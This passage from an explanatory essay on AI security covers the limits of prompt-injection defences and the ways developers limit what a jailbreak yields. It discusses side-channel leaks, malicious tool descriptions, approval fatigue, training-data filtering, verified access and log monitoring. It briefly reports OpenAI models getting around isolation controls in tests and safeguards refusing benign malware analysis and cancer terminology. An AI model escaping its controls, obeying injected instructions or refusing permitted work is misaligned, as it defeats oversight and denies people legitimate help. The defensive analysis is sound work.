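An attacker may also learn secrets from what the agent does. Suppose the planner writes a program that checks a customer's notes and visits a nut supplier's website only if the notes mention no allergy. The supplier can infer something about the notes from whether the agent visits, even though the agent never sends them anywhere. Each yes-or-no choice like this reveals at most one bit, but twenty could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to reveal a six-digit door code. An attacker can't add those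 choices to the program, so he would need a request that happened to produce them. The timing of an agent's actions and the size of its network messages can also leak information, and the FIDES proof doesn't cover either.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL researchers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies. Mistakes in the labels are just as serious. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The system hid the transaction descriptions because strangers can write them, but treated the amounts as trusted. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but a stranger who could make a large payment into the account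 might be able to trigger the same change.

When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, the system usually asks the user, and users get tired of being asked. Willison expects people who see constant requests for approval to click "OK" as fast as they can. He mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. In the earlier example, the caterer's problem is worse if the client is new, because his real address isn't among her contacts either, and the agent asks her to approve it just as it would the attacker's. She needs to see where the address came from, and ideally to check it by phone. Kolluri and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but they assumed that the user rejects every malicious action. The reduction in approval requests therefore helps security as well as convenience, since a person who gets two requests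 a day is more likely to read them than one who gets 50.

Finally, these designs trust the planner, the tools and the user. A malicious tool's description can contain an instruction, which the planner reads before it writes the plan. The planner might also misbehave without any injection. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during internal tests, and OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that prevention also requires alignment, monitoring and other safeguards. An attacker who is the agent's user doesn't need an injection, because the planner treats the user's requests as trusted.

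## Limiting what a successful jailbreak yields

Suppose the caterer builds her recipe assistant on CaMeL, and a cook asks it for a story in which a baker reads out her peanut biscuit recipe. CaMeL won't stop this. It prevents untrusted text from steering the agent, but the only text here is the cook's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The planner writes a one-line program that answers the request, and the system shows the answer to the cook. That breaks no rule about where data came from or who may read it. Non-interference has the same gap, because it covers changes in the untrusted text d while the user's request u stays the same, and a jailbreak changes u.

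Permissions still help when the harm is an action. If a cook talks the ordering agent into buying peanut butter, the ordering software rejects the item because it checks only the order, regardless of whether the cook gave the instruction or a stranger planted it. But the assistant needs only permission to answer in order to give a recipe, and the caterer can't remove that permission without switching the assistant off. She can still choose a model that doesn't know the recipe, limit who can use a model that does, or try to identify the cook afterwards.

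### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A jailbreak cannot extract information that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological weapons from the training data.

Their filter has two stages. A blocklist searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", which a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training data, and about 92% of documents passed this way without a further check. A small classifier then checks the rest and keeps the ones that are ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version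 without the classifier, which removed everything the blocklist caught.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped items that other models could answer without reading the question, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

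Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid Circuit Breakers, the safeguard the researchers used for comparison, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the weapons test.

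Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so computing power would not hold back a serious attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good training material might. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 to make the test and its accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This is a serious gap for a model that can search the web, although a user who can find the right paper needs the model less.

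The developer of a closed model can use the same property. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. The caterer could rent a model trained without any text about peanuts and keep her nut recipes in a file that only the head cook can open.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness and compliance don't depend on any particular fact. They also tried training models on false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the weapons test. All these models were small and weaker than others of their size, and a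 multiple-choice test is only a rough measure of how much help someone would get with a weapon.

### Why removing hacking material had a smaller effect

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data but kept general coding material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained on the unfiltered data. The released model still outperformed its predecessor.

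The removal doubled the model's task failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still scored about nine tenths as high as the version without the removal.

This suggests that most of the model's hacking ability comes from its general skill with code, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A programmer who understands a program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it, even without having read about hacking. Nobody can work out the results of a virology experiment this way. If this explanation of the model's hacking ability is right, a developer can't remove much more of that ability without making the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

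Another possible explanation is that Moonshot removed too little. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a later stage of training, and from its reinforcement learning exercises. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. If Moonshot left descriptions of attacks in the earlier, larger body of training text, the model could have learned from them.

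A single score also doesn't show which tasks the model can no longer do. Losing the ability to carry out the most difficult attacks would matter much more than losing routine ones that any criminal can already buy. The score doesn't measure how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing skill back in, either. Retraining may be easier for hacking than for biology, because a computer can set hacking exercises and automatically check whether an attack worked.

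### Giving the stronger model to fewer people

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the knowledge in the model and restrict who can use it. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic points out that a professional tester differs from a criminal in who they are and whose permission they have, so it makes sense to check the person as well as the request.

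The arrangement has become more elaborate since June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the security programme has offered three levels of access since October and is open to applicants on any paid plan. Developers can also lift safeguards one subject at a time. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The safeguards against hacking would stay in place, which would limit what someone could do with a biologist's stolen login.

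Everyone else gets Fable, and when its classifiers flag a request, a weaker model answers. In Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 handles flagged questions about hacking and Opus 5 handles those about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2025. Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* describes systems that block suspicious requests or divert them to less capable models, along with graded access for security professionals.

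A fallback model limits what an attacker gets from a request that a classifier has caught. It doesn't help with a jailbreak that the classifier misses, because Fable then answers with the full ability of the shared model. It does indirectly reduce the number of missed jailbreaks, because diverting a harmless request does less damage than refusing it, so the developer can flag more requests. A company that is more worried can withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders would then have to steal an account to jailbreak it.

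Anthropic also limits the answers given by a security product that runs on Mythos. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users receive only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and a person has to approve each fix. Companies can therefore benefit from the stronger model without verification. This is similar to the restricted answers in the map-reduce pattern, and it reduces what a malicious customer could obtain, though a list of flaws would still be useful to someone who had scanned another company's code.

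### What restricted access costs honest users

Mistakes in these systems mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain a piece of malware that targets Claude Code itself. The tool refused and directed him to the verification programme. Anthropic later published a list for Fable 5 that counts taking malware apart to understand it as a benign use. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* describes how the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the same model's safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

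In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi replies to critics of Fable that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so the realistic alternative to using a weaker model for about 5% of requests was using it for all of them. That is a good answer for someone who is diverted occasionally, but a virologist whose questions nearly all go to the weaker model gains very little. The burden is falling, as Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the safeguards just as robust.

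Verification also ends anonymity. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verification to the identity checks banks must carry out on customers, and notes that a researcher now has to attach a name and an organisation to offensive security work. This is hardest on independent researchers, who find many software flaws and may have no employer to vouch for them. Verification also gives AI companies a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that a security company's competitive position now depends partly on which models it can get.

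### Looking for the attacker afterwards

After a jailbreak has worked, the developer can still notice a pattern and close the account if it has kept records. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it previously discarded immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage by governments and extortion with stolen data as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

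By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. Each viewing goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

Monitoring works best against harm that takes many requests. A criminal who needs help throughout a long attack on a company's network has to keep coming back, and each request is another chance to catch him. Someone who needs a single answer may never return. A patient attacker can also collect harmless-looking parts of a forbidden answer over several months or from several AI companies, leaving each one with too little evidence to connect the requests.

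Closing accounts is more effective when combined with identity checks. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 1% chance of success and an account lasted for ten attempts, the attacker would need about ten accounts on average. Opening that many would take an evening if each account required only an email address, but would be much harder if each required a verified person and employer. The service also has to be sure that the attempts are suspicious, since most of the requests a classifier blocks are innocent.

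Many businesses objected to the retention rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing confidential data would break privacy rules. In September Anthropic offered a compromise, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse across sessions and accounts and send any warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that nobody at Anthropic reads these warnings, so the customer has to find staff to deal with them.

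This suits a bank with a stolen login or a dishonest employee, because the bank also wants to stop the misuse. It would be much weaker if the customer were the attacker, since the warning would go to him. OpenAI began testing a version in August that handles that case better. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers.

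Until Anthropic's new system is ready, some customers can use its models with no data retention. They include eligible members of the security verification programme, who have access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic argues that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so for now it is relying on having vetted these customers well.

### Attackers who move to another model

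All these measures protect only one company's models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several more, so security depends largely on the least protected capable model within reach. Further spending on Fable's safeguards won't stop an attacker who would be satisfied with an answer from Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's software could jailbreak for about $58. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum standard of safeguards when they buy AI systems, which would put pressure on the developers with the weakest safeguards.

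That would not affect models people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can't close the accounts of people running their own copies or patch those copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Forkast notes that people can run Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on machines with no internet connection, where no one can monitor them. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and The Decoder quotes its warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On those figures, restricting a new ability to verified users keeps it from everyone else for less than a year.

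A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to search their software with the stronger model and repair it before attackers have anything comparable. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in the Firefox browser. But Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's bug-finding results, so Mozilla has to repeat the work with every new model. Unmaintained software does not benefit from the delay. Delay probably helps less in biology, because there is no equivalent of a software update for people.

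Making jailbreaks harder helps because many attackers have limited patience and skill. FAR.AI says an attacker may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention before finding a vulnerable model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

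How much an attacker loses by switching to a weaker model depends on what he wants. Any model can write a peanut recipe, so a determined cook who is blocked by the caterer's safeguards can get one from a different chatbot. But a weaker model can't give him a software flaw that only the best models can find. Restricting access is therefore most useful for abilities that are new and rare, and becomes less useful as other models catch up.

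### Matching the measures to the harm

| Kind of harm | Measures that still help after a prompt gets through | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Precise dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen | Filtering training data; keeping sensitive databases for verified users | The user supplies the missing facts |
| Skilled work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws | Verified access to the strongest model; products that return only findings or patches | Much of the skill comes from general coding ability, and open models catch up |
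| Misuse that takes many requests, such as a long cyberattack | Stored records, monitoring across conversations, account closures | The attacker spreads the work over several accounts or companies |
| A forbidden answer assembled from permitted parts | Monitoring across conversations | Each part looks harmless, and the parts may be months apart |
| Insults and other abusive text | Output filters; account closures | Filtering training data does little, and almost any other model can write the text |
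| A harmful action that the user requests from an agent | Limited permissions, spending limits, a sandbox | The user may have a legitimate need for the same permission |
| A harmful action that a third party triggers by prompt injection | Limited permissions, privilege separation, checks on where data came from | False information can still mislead the agent or its user |
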